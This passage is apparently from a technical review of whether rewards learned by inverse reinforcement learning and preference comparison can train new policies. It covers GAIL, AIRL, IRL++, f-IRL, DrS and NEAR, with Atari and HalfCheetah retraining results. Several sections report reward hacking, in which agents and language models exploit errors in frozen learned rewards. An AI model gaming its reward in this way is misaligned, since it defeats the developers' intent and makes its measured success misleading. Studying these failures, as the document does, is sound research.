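Only an eighth of the 0.4-metre cube lies inside the original one, yet AIRL's reward worked well there. About a twentieth of the 0.55-metre cube lies inside the original, and retraining on AIRL's reward did no better there than reusing its old policy. The reused AIRL and GAIL policies performed almost identically at every width. AIRL's advantage in the middle row therefore came from retraining, which Szot and colleagues didn't try with GAIL's reward.

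### Watching experts in several environments

AIRL resolves the ambiguity between rewards by assuming that the true reward depends only on the state. The alternative is to collect more informative demonstrations. If experts pursue the same reward under two different dynamics, the reward has to explain both policies:

$$\alpha\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]=\alpha\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

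Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward can determine it up to a constant if their environments are different enough, even when the reward depends on actions as well as states. Each expert's behavior is compatible with a family of rewards, one for each possible value function. Setting the two experts' rewards equal gives one equation for each action in each state, and the unknowns are the two value functions, $v_1$ and $v_2$. In a network of 100 junctions with four roads leaving each, there are 400 equations for 200 unknowns.

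The example of the hall and its rooms shows what "different enough" means. Watching an expert after someone swaps the rooms rules out the reward for taking the left door, but not the reward of 2, −1 and −3, because every trip still alternates between the hall and a room. Seeing an expert go to the charging room when it could wait in the hall rules out that second reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difference geometrically. In each environment, some changes to the reward leave the expert's behaviour the same, and these changes form a subspace. Two environments can be compared by the principal angles between their subspaces, which generalize the angle between two lines. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expert's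 behaviour in any environment. They prove that the recovered reward transfers better when the second angle is larger. Swapping the rooms leaves the second angle at zero, while letting the robot wait makes it positive.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so the next problem is choosing which environments to collect them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-phase method. It first asks the expert for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

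After the first phase, the expected loss from using the learned reward provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In environments outside the available set, any part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments, then measured its largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

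| Source of the demonstrations | What was used in the new environments | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen actively from the start | Retrained on the learned reward | 12.6 |
| Two-phase method | Retrained on the learned reward | 13.6 |
| Every environment in turn | Retrained on the learned reward | 19.6 |
| One environment, behavioural cloning | Cloned policy, moved | 20.0 |
| One environment, non-adversarial IRL | Retrained on the learned reward | 24.4 |
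| One environment, GAIL | Retrained on the learned reward | 96.1 |

Villin and colleagues' protocol trains a new policy on GAIL's reward in each environment, which is the comparison missing from the ant experiments. Policies trained on GAIL's reward did far worse than a cloned policy, and those trained on the non-adversarial reward from a single environment did slightly worse. These rewards could depend on the action, so nothing resolved the ambiguity left by one expert. Learning a reward was better than copying the policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

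In a second experiment with 100 small mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert with an entropy bonus moves at random in such a maze, which shows that the reachable squares are all equally valuable.

The first phase, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse in practice. The method also assumes a known entropy weight and a reward that is linear in known features. Villin and colleagues tested it only in small environments where they could calculate optimal policies, so it is unproven on robots.

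### What each test can catch

A transfer test can show that a learned reward only encodes the expert's behaviour. If the reward is the logarithm of the expert's policy, a policy retrained on it does well in the original environment but fails in one where the expert's old choices are bad. Testing from new starting points can also show that a reward gives no guidance outside the region covered by the demonstrations, as with AIRL's X.

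Retraining in the same environment can catch errors that a change of environment hides. Suppose the hall has a third door, leading to a storeroom where the learned reward is wrongly set at 5 per step. The in-loop policy may never have opened that door, but a new policy trained in the same building could find the storeroom and keep going back. If the door is locked in the altered building, the reward passes the transfer test despite the error.

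Retraining in the same environment also helps explain a failed transfer. Guided cost learning's reward had already failed from the old starting points, where the score was 2.07, so the score of 1.60 from new ones isn't evidence of a failure to generalise. Fu and colleagues don't report retraining on the ordinary ant with the reward that earned 130.3 on the disabled one, so the shortfall from 315.5 could come from the change of body or from a fault the reward already had.

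## Do rewards learned from preferences fail in the same way?

Rewards learned from preferences can also fail to train a new policy, even though these methods don't use a discriminator. In three of nine Atari games, new agents exploited errors in frozen rewards from successful runs. On HalfCheetah, giving the in-loop policy more training improved it but made retrained policies worse. The most likely cause is that the comparisons cover too little of the behaviour that a new policy starts with or discovers later.

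### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Preference-based methods show someone two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually turn the answers into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors from pairwise results. Let $R(\sigma)$ be the learned reward summed over clip $\sigma$. The model assumes that the probability of preferring the first clip is

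$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\exp R(\sigma_1)}{\exp R(\sigma_1)+\exp R(\sigma_2)}.$$

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the reward to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

The policy supplies the clips, which creates a loop:

1. The current policy acts, and the algorithm stores clips of its behaviour.
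2. A person, or a program that knows the true reward, compares pairs of clips.
3. The algorithm updates the reward using all the comparisons collected so far.
4. RL improves the policy under the new reward, and the loop starts again.

The preference-learning loop lacks several features that could explain why adversarial rewards fail. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so its output flattens once the two match. Preferences depend instead on what happens in the clips, so a good clip is still preferred to a bad one however skilled the policy becomes. Old comparisons also stay in the training set, so the reward model is less likely to forget what it learned from them.

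Comparisons also leave less room for reward shaping than demonstrations of optimal behaviour, which can't distinguish a shaped reward from an unshaped one. Without discounting, the shaping terms in a clip add up to the potential of its last state minus that of its first. Two clips usually start and end in different states, so the shaped and unshaped rewards predict different choices between them. If retraining still fails with rewards learned from comparisons, the cause is probably something other than shaping.

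### Frozen rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated human players and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score, so human error could not have caused failures in those experiments.

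Ibarz and colleagues checked the learned rewards by freezing the reward from the best run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents didn't do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward might be expected to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

In those three games, the learned reward rose during retraining while the game score fell, so RL had optimised the reward and the reward was wrong. Sapora and colleagues' GAIL experiment left open whether the reward or the optimisation was at fault, because their new policies might have been stuck.

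The original agents could also find such loopholes, but clips of an exploit then entered the comparisons and lost to better clips, which lowered the learned reward for that exploit. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score during joint training but found persistent exploitation only when the reward was frozen.

All three failures came from the games that Ibarz and colleagues had chosen because they are hard to explore, and an agent rarely gets far in them without demonstrations. The original agents may have followed the human players along a narrow path, leaving much of each game out of the comparisons. On Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the program's comparisons matched the true score well on the original agent's own play, so checking it there would not have revealed the problem.

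### More training for the policy, a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make retraining fail. On HalfCheetah, they learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. For each comparison, a program sampled the preferred clip using Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the true reward.

They varied the in-loop policy's total training from 1 million steps (20,000 per round) to 8 million (160,000 per round), while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They ran fifty retrainings for each training length.

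With a larger budget, the in-loop policy earned more ground-truth return and the retrained policies earned less. A researcher who chose the budget by the in-loop policy's return would have picked the worst reward for retraining.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mix of clips. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips came from behaviour with a high true reward, while in a run with 1 million steps they were spread more evenly from poor to good behaviour. A policy that improves quickly spends most rounds running well, so most of the roughly 40 comparisons in each round are between two good runs. The reward learns to tell fast running from slightly faster running, but learns little about how to progress from flailing to running, which is where a new policy has to start.

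Discriminators can have the same coverage problem, but here the evidence comes from changing one setting and measuring retrained policies. That evidence is incomplete because changing the budget changed both the clips and the in-loop policy. A more direct test would keep the budget at 8 million steps and reserve a share of the comparisons for clips from early training. If the retrained policies recovered, poor coverage would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. Plotting the learned reward during retraining, as Ibarz and colleagues did, would also show whether the new policies got stuck or found behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly.

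The HalfCheetah result also limits the case for dual methods, which optimise the policy fully in every round. In IRL, a better-optimised policy gives the reward update a more accurate comparison with the expert. In preference learning, the policy affects the reward only by supplying clips, so a better policy can produce worse data. Extra training also doesn't guarantee that the in-loop policy is optimal for the current reward. If the policy starts from a decent gait, 160,000 steps of training may refine that gait without finding what a new policy would find.

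The budget effect did not appear in a small grid world, where an agent started in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid and earned a reward of 10 for reaching another corner. More training didn't make the retrained policies noticeably worse, and they did slightly better than the in-loop ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy in such a simple task either becomes optimal for the learned reward in every round, so that retraining gives the same result, or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

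After 400,000 steps, the learned reward began to move away from the true reward as measured by EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. Policies retrained on the learned reward still did just as well as before, so a reward can become less accurate overall without becoming less useful for training.

### False rewards in an unvisited room

A second grid world shows more clearly how missing data can mislead a new policy. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inner and an outer room, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The in-loop policy usually stays there, so few comparisons show the outer room.

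McKinney and colleagues learned rewards with 20 random seeds and calculated the optimal policy for each reward directly, so RL could not have caused any failures. When the reward was a single neural network, some retrained policies did much better than their in-loop policies, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

The network has a separate input for each cell of the grid. If a cell never appears in the comparisons, training never adjusts the weights attached to its input, so the cell's score depends partly on the random starting values of those weights. With almost 200 cells in the outer room, one of them may by chance score higher than anything in the inner room. The optimal policy then goes to that cell and stays there.

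Averaging several networks makes such accidents rarer. McKinney and colleagues trained five networks on different random resamples of the comparisons, put their outputs on the same scale and used the mean as the reward. If the networks' errors at an unvisited cell are independent, averaging five of them reduces the error's standard deviation to $1/\sqrt5$, or about 45%, of that of a single network. In well-covered cells the networks mostly agree, so averaging changes the reward little.

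With this ensemble, every retrained policy did at least as well as its in-loop policy. The in-loop policies' scores hardly changed, so the in-loop test would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

Averaging the five networks can't remove an error they all share. The evidence for the ensemble also comes from a small grid, where unvisited cells are easy to identify, and the true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a linear function of what the network observes. McKinney and colleagues warn that using an ensemble or reducing in-loop training may not solve the problem in larger tasks.

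### Why low error on the data isn't enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a learned reward $\hat r$ by its average error on the data,

$$\varepsilon=\sum_{s,a}D(s,a)\,\frac{|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|}{\text{range of }r},$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the share of the data that consists of action $a$ in state $s$. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its true return falls short of the best possible return. Regret is scaled so that 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst.

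A learned reward can have a low average error and still lead to high regret. For example, suppose a bad policy's state-action pairs make up less than 1% of the data. If the learned reward gives all those pairs the highest value that the true reward takes anywhere, and is exactly right everywhere else, its average error is below 1%. But the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward, because it collects the maximum reward at every step.

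Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't rule this reward out, because $\varepsilon$ is the average error over the whole distribution. A held-out test set from the same distribution would also show an error of less than 1%. Finding the problem requires data from the places the bad policy visits, and training a new policy on the frozen reward is one way to get it.

Low error guarantees low regret if every state-action pair appears in the data and the error is low enough, but it may have to be very low. An average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of up to $\varepsilon/D(s,a)$ at a pair that makes up a fraction $D(s,a)$ of the data. If a pair makes up one millionth of the data, its learned reward can be wrong by the full reward range while adding only one millionth of that range to the average error.

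Fluri and colleagues also prove similar results for a kind of training common with language models, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. The theorems show that bad rewards with low error exist, but not that ordinary training will produce them. The Atari games and the two-room grid show that ordinary training sometimes produces such rewards.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

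A method can also reduce the problem by starting with a reward that already makes some sense outside the data. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward written by a person and learn a correction $g$ from preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) compares the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a fixed reference policy in each round. In one task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The written reward puts too much weight on the cost of treatment, so a policy trained on it neglects the patient's health.

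Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite McKinney and colleagues' findings as the reason for testing their own rewards by retraining. They trained new policies with different seeds on the repaired rewards for insulin, motorway traffic and pandemic restrictions. The new policies performed almost optimally in all three tasks when trained for the same number of steps as the policies used during repair.

When they then trained the policies for longer, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during repair. A user can follow this rule without access to the true reward. However, it doesn't fix the insulin reward, and a more efficient RL algorithm might reach the bad behaviour within the same number of steps.

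Other experiments with PBRR suggest why its rewards mostly survived retraining. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference to performance. The authors conclude that the reference policy matters because it adds a range of behaviour to the comparisons, not because it is skilled. When half of the comparisons were instead between two trajectories from the current policy, learning became less stable and needed more data, although this mix eventually did better in the pandemic task. These results fit the coverage hypothesis, but they come from policies trained during repair, not from the retraining test.

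PBRR's performance also depends on the written reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced that reward with a random neural network in a small grid world, PBRR no longer reached near-optimal performance. Its retraining results therefore don't show that preferences alone would have produced a reusable reward.

### Rewards for language models

Developers of language models often fit a reward to human preferences, freeze it and then train a model on it. Evaluating that model is therefore a kind of retraining test for the reward. As in the *IR³* experiment, this test is easier than one that starts from random behaviour, and a penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point.

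Even so, the frozen reward can mislead the model. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to exploit a reward fitted to preferences. They also cite a study in which a reward model predicted human choices less accurately for answers it scored highly. This is a serious weakness in a training signal because RL pushes the model towards those answers.

Rewards for written reasoning can also be learned from demonstrations, without human preferences. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learned a score for each token from solutions written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alternating between updates to the reward and to a policy. They then tested the reward directly by freezing it and using it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

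The new model received no signal about whether its final answers were correct. It still improved substantially and performed about as well as a model trained on correct answers. In another test, Wu and colleagues used only problems that the base model had failed to solve. A model trained with the learned reward improved sooner and reached higher final accuracy than one trained with a reward for correct answers, which gives little guidance while almost every answer is wrong.

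This is good evidence that a frozen reasoning reward can be useful, but the setup differs from the robot experiments in two ways. First, the policy retrained "from scratch" started from a pretrained model, and the reward was a fine-tuned version of the same model. Second, the reward learned from more than demonstrations. During joint training, Wu and colleagues checked the policy's final answers, treated its correct solutions as extra expert examples and used only its incorrect solutions as negative examples. The reward therefore learned partly to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, which remains possible when the policy starts to match the expert. Wu and colleagues report that sorting the solutions this way made training much more stable.

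*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a critic to compare a model's answer with an expert's and identify the expert's. On an arithmetic puzzle, this method reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for supervised training on the expert answers and 57.7% for RL with an answer checker. The 54.4% is an in-loop score, because the policy and critic trained together and shared the same weights. Training a fresh model on a frozen copy of the critic would require an expert answer to every new question, since the critic's reward comes from comparing the model's answer with the expert's.

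Fanconi and colleagues reuse their learned rewards without training a new model. They sample 16 answers to each question and pick the one with the highest learned reward. This was more accurate than picking at random in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and type of reward. Rewards learned with other models, and often on other datasets, also improved the choice among a Qwen2.5 model's answers in all 18 combinations tested.

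One of these rewards was more useful than its in-loop score suggested. The every-token reward for school mathematics produced a policy that answered only 38.4% of problems correctly, but using the same reward to choose among 16 of that policy's answers to each problem raised accuracy to 55.7%. This is a much milder test than retraining, because it can only select mistakes the model already makes, while RL can train a model to make new ones that the reward scores even higher.

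## Which training methods yield rewards that a fresh policy can use?

Several methods, addressing different causes of failure, have produced rewards that can train a new policy from scratch. IRL++ keeps the adversarial loop but trains its discriminators on a wider range of behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL adjust the reward until its optimal policy matches the expert. DrS trains discriminators to separate success from failure instead of expert from learner. Random expert distillation, NEAR and LFIRL fit a reward without training a policy alongside it. Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL have the best direct evidence in the original environment. The largest test on new tasks used DrS, which requires information beyond demonstrations.

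### Repairing the adversarial loop

Sapora and colleagues built IRL++ by adding a buffer, an ensemble and random resets to their GAIL-based learner. Each round works as follows:

1. Five policies act in the environment, and the algorithm adds their trajectories to a store of everything that earlier versions of the policies did.
2. Each of five discriminators takes a gradient step that raises its output on the expert's trajectories and lowers it on those of one policy, past and present.
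3. The policies take a small PPO step, with the average of the five discriminators' outputs as the reward.
4. Occasionally, the algorithm resets a policy to random weights. The probability of a reset falls linearly over the course of training.

(The published pseudocode puts a minus sign in front of the average in step 3. Taken literally, that would train the policies to avoid the expert's behaviour, so it is presumably a misprint.)

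The buffer is meant to prevent forgetting, and the ensemble makes one discriminator's error in an unfamiliar state less likely to dominate the reward. After a reset, the policy stumbles and falls again, so even a late discriminator gets data on the kind of behaviour a new policy starts with. Sapora and colleagues describe the resets as a gradual change from a dual method to a primal one.

To find out which parts matter, they added single parts to the plain method and removed single parts from the full method. The table gives the correlation between the learned and true rewards on Ant.

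| Version | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Plain IRL with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Plain IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Full method with a larger reward network | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Resets matter most. With five agents, adding them to plain IRL gives almost the full method's correlation, and removing them from the full method loses most of it. Removing the buffer also lowers the full method's correlation, from 0.67 to 0.57, or about 3.7 standard errors. The full method's lead over plain IRL with resets is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it is less certain that the other parts together improve on resets alone. With one agent, the standard errors for these versions range from 0.04 to 0.16, too large to rank most of them.

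Using five agents instead of one raised the correlation in every row but required more interaction with the environment. Using a larger reward network lowered the correlation, so the plain method's problem wasn't that its network was too small to represent the task.

Resets worked better than the buffer alone, which suggests that frozen rewards fail partly because of poor coverage of early behaviour, and not only because of forgetting. A buffer can only replay what earlier policies did, while a reset produces new clumsy behaviour for the current discriminator to judge. If forgetting were the only problem, the buffer should have done about as well as the resets.

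However, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation on the states that the learner visited, and resets can change which states those are. If the sample includes more falls and stumbles, its states are easier to tell apart, and the correlation can rise even if the reward is no better on any given state. Scoring every version on one fixed set of states would remove this problem. Retraining a policy on each version's reward would be better still, but the ablation reports only correlations. The retraining experiments compared IRL++ as a whole with the plain method, and the rewards from IRL++ trained much better policies.

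### Evolving a shaping term

New policies learned slowly from IRL++'s rewards on Walker and Ant, so the full method, EvIL, adds a shaping term chosen to speed up retraining. The potential in such a term is usually an estimate of the optimal policy's value function. That estimate tends to be accurate only in states that a good policy visits, whereas a new policy needs guidance most in the states it visits while it is still bad.

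EvIL instead searches for a potential by trial and error, using an evolution strategy:

1. Start with a neural network $\Phi_\theta$ as the potential, and make 64 copies with small random changes $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to its parameters.
2. For each copy, train a new policy from scratch on the frozen IRL++ reward plus that copy's shaping term.
3. Record the area $A_i$ under the policy's learning curve, which is larger when the return rises sooner.
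4. Move the parameters towards the changes that gave larger areas:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{64\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{64}A_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The learning curve shows return under the learned reward, since the true reward is hidden. A potential can't enlarge the area just by paying out more, because the shaping terms cancel over an episode. Nor can it repair a reward that favours the wrong behaviour, in which case it would only help new policies find that behaviour sooner.

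The search requires a lot of interaction with the environment. Sapora and colleagues ran 300 generations for each robot, or 19,200 training runs (an appendix lists 600 generations, which would double that). The runs for Hopper and Walker covered only the first 20% of training, so the search for each robot took as much interaction as 3,840 full runs. Ant and Humanoid used longer runs in the last 100 generations, so each took the equivalent of 5,120 full runs. Sapora and colleagues accept that on a real robot the search would use more interaction than it saves. They propose evolving the potential in a simulator, where steps are easier to collect, and then retraining on the real robot.

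New policies trained with the evolved term matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points higher than policies trained on the plain method's reward. Shaping with the expert's own value function, which a user wouldn't normally have, helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots.

Sapora and colleagues then changed the environment in two ways. In one test, a random action replaced the policy's choice 5% of the time. In the other, they sampled new limb lengths and joint ranges for ten variants of each robot. Hopper's foot, for example, could be up to 10% longer or shorter. In both tests they retrained policies on the frozen rewards, and EvIL did better than IRL++, which did better than a behavioural clone. The clone got much worse when the limbs changed.

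EvIL's policies also reached higher final returns when actions were sometimes random. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the policies trained without it must not have reached the optimum. The comparisons show the value of retraining and shaping in a changed environment, but they don't include the plain method's reward, so they don't show how much the repairs to the loop contributed.

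### Following the reward through to its policy

Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL treat the policy as a consequence of the reward. They calculate how a small change to the reward would change the optimal policy, then adjust the reward to bring that policy closer to the expert.

For maximum-entropy IRL, the update is simple. It changes the reward's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big],$$

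which raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the current optimal policy $\pi_\theta$ goes. This makes the expert's whole trajectories more probable.

The f-IRL method compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state, whatever the order of the visits. Let $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\theta(s)$ be these frequencies. The method minimises an f-divergence between them, a family of measures that includes the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences. Ni and colleagues derive the gradient from the distribution of trajectories under the optimal policy with an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$. If transitions are deterministic, a trajectory's probability is proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward}/\alpha)$. Raising the reward in one state $s^*$ makes every trajectory through $s^*$ more likely, along with the other states on those trajectories. If $\eta(s)$ is the number of visits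 to $s$ in a trajectory of $T$ steps, then

$$\frac{\partial\rho_\theta(s)}{\partial r(s^*)}=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(\eta(s),\eta(s^*)\big).$$

A higher reward at $s^*$ therefore increases visits to states that tend to occur on the same trajectories as $s^*$. Adding up these effects over all states gives the gradient of the divergence $L$:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big(\sum_t h\Big(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\Big),\;\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big).$$

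Its parts work as follows:

- The ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$ is above 1 in states that the learner visits too rarely and below 1 in states that it visits too often.
- The function $h$ depends on the choice of divergence, but it always falls as the ratio rises. For the forward KL divergence, $h(u)=-u$. The first sum is therefore low for trajectories through neglected states.
- The second sum gives the change in a trajectory's total reward when each parameter increases slightly.
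- The covariance compares the learner's own trajectories with one another. It is negative for a parameter that mainly rewards trajectories through neglected states, so gradient descent increases that parameter.
- The factor $1/\alpha$ reflects how strongly the policy responds to the reward. A large entropy bonus makes the policy more random and less sensitive to it.

In the Left/Right task, the expert goes Left 80% of the time. With an initial reward of zero for both actions and an entropy weight of 1, the learner goes each way half the time, so the expert-to-learner probability ratios are 1.6 for Left and 0.4 for Right. With the forward KL divergence, the gradient is −0.3 for Left's reward and +0.3 for Right's. Gradient descent raises Left's reward and lowers Right's until they differ by $\log 4$, when the learner also goes Left 80% of the time. Both ratios are then 1, the covariance is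 zero and the reward stops changing.

GAIL depends on the same ratio, but its reward is a function of that ratio, so a flat ratio gives a flat reward. f-IRL uses the ratio only to update a separate reward network, so a flat ratio leaves that network unchanged, including the difference of $\log 4$. f-IRL also estimates the ratio with a discriminator, as $D/(1-D)$, which shows that a discriminator doesn't harm the reward as long as its output isn't used as the reward.

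In practice, each reward update is a single gradient step, taken after ten more episodes of policy training and an update to the discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's states from the policy's.

When the learner is far from the expert, its trajectories contain little information about where the expert goes. Ni and colleagues therefore calculate the covariance over an equal mix of expert and learner trajectories. This biases the gradient, but the bias disappears once the learner matches the expert. In their retraining tests, new policies trained on rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL performed about as well as the policies trained alongside those rewards.

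f-IRL can also work without demonstrations if the user specifies how often each state should occur. Ni and colleagues learned their square-room reward this way, then reused it as a shaping potential for a different task, in which reaching the far corner gave a reward of 1 and reaching either of two easier corners gave 0.1. Soft actor-critic alone always ended up at one of the easier corners. Adding the frozen reward as a potential helped it reach higher returns without changing which policy was optimal.

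### Separating success from failure

A discriminator can also stay informative if the difference it learns doesn't disappear as the policy improves. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trains discriminators to tell successful trajectories from failed ones. A trajectory that puts an object in the right place differs from one that drops it, even if a good learner can't be distinguished from an expert. The method stores past trajectories, so it still has failures to learn from when the current policy nearly always succeeds.

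DrS also divides a task into stages. For opening a cabinet door, simple checks report whether the robot has grasped the handle, whether the door is open far enough and whether it has stopped moving. The method trains an ordinary soft actor-critic policy and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy and label each trajectory with the highest stage it reached.
2. For each stage $k$, train a discriminator to separate trajectories that got beyond stage $k$ from those that did not.
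3. Train the policy on the reward

$$R(s')=k+\tfrac13\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big),$$

where $k$ is the stage of the new state $s'$ and $D_k$ is that stage's discriminator.

The tanh function keeps the second term between −1/3 and 1/3. The reward is therefore at most 1.33 in stage 1 and at least 1.67 in stage 2, so a state in a later stage always gets a higher reward. Within a stage, the discriminator gives more reward to states that resemble those on trajectories that went further.

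Mu and colleagues froze the rewards learned by their method, DrS, and trained new policies on objects those rewards had never covered. For picking up and placing objects, they learned the reward on 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600 others. For turning taps, they learned it on 10 taps and reused it on 50 others, and for opening cabinet doors, they learned it on 4 doors and reused it on 6 others. In all three task families, new policies did better with the learned reward than with a reward based on the stage number alone. For placing objects and turning taps, they did about as well as policies trained on hand-written rewards. The hand-written reward for cabinet doors took more than a month to design and over 100 lines of code, while DrS needed two short checks.

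In an ablation on the pick-and-place tasks, separating success from failure wasn't enough to make a reward reusable. Mu and colleagues tested DrS with only the final success signal, and GAIL's reward combined with the stage number. At the end of reward learning, both versions' in-loop policies succeeded about as often as full DrS's, so the in-loop test would have rated all three rewards about equally. But neither version's frozen reward could train new policies on the new objects.

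Merging three stages into two still gave a usable reward, though new policies learned more slowly. Merging them into one did not. A single discriminator then has to score everything from the first approach to the final placement, and Mu and colleagues suggest that a shorter part of the task is easier to learn. They retrained policies only on new objects, so the one-stage reward might still have worked on the original ones.

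### Fitting the reward without a policy loop

Another way to keep a changing policy from spoiling the reward is to finish the reward first. Random expert distillation, which Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues proposed in 2019, rewards a policy for staying where the expert has been. It uses two neural networks:

1. Initialise a network $g$ at random and never train it.
2. Train a second network $\hat g$ to reproduce $g$'s outputs on the expert's state-action pairs.
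3. Freeze both networks and train a policy on the reward $r(s,a)=\exp\big(-\beta\,\|\hat g(s,a)-g(s,a)\|^2\big)$, where $\beta$ sets how fast the reward falls.

The networks' outputs match near the expert's data, where the reward is close to 1, and usually differ elsewhere, where it is lower. This reward is fixed and doesn't depend on how often the learner visits a state, so a policy may be able to exploit it. Suppose the expert pauses at a door before going through. The pause is in the data, so a policy that waits at the door forever collects nearly the full reward at every step. Under GAIL, the reward for waiting would fall as the learner waited more often than the expert.

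NEAR learns a smoother measure of closeness to the expert. It takes pairs of consecutive expert states, adds random noise of varying size and trains a network $e$ whose gradient points from each noisy pair $x'$ back to the original pair $x$:

$$\min_e\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\nabla_{x'}e(x',\sigma)-\frac{x-x'}{\sigma^2}\Big\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With a single expert pair, the solution is a smooth hill with its peak at that pair. With many, the hills merge into a landscape that is highest where the expert's data are dense. Large amounts of noise teach the network which way is up even far from the data, where a discriminator's output can be anything.

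*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. The policy starts with the reward for the largest level, moves to the next when its return has risen enough and moves back if the return drops. NEAR computes the reward at every level by dividing the output of a single network by the noise level $\sigma$, so each move to a smaller level multiplies the reward by about 1.17 without changing how it ranks behaviours. The change of scale can still affect learning, because NEAR subtracts the recent average return from the reward and applies a tanh function to the result before training the policy. Anyone who freezes a NEAR reward for reuse has to keep this processing too.

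The approach depends on having enough examples to estimate the expert's density. On the two motions with only one recorded clip, NEAR's pose errors were 0.66 and 0.78, compared with 0.41 and 0.58 for the adversarial method AMP. Policies trained with either method also tended to get stuck if the data contained the same movement in both directions, because a policy could rock back and forth while every step resembled the expert.

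LFIRL avoids judging states by how familiar they look. Instead, it infers how the expert values its actions. It starts by training a diffusion policy, a model that generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. To do this, the model learns which small change to an action would make it more typical of the expert. If the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and the reference policy chooses actions uniformly, that direction also tells how the action's value changes:

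$$\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=\frac1\alpha\nabla_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Chen and colleagues turn this into a reward in three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Train a network $\hat Q$ whose gradient matches the diffusion policy's, with an extra penalty if an expert action doesn't score higher than slightly altered ones. Then fit the soft value $\hat V$ of each state to $\hat Q$.
2. Learn an offset $b(s)$ for each state, add it to $\hat Q$ and fit the soft value again.
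3. Train a reward network on the difference $r=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ between the corrected values.

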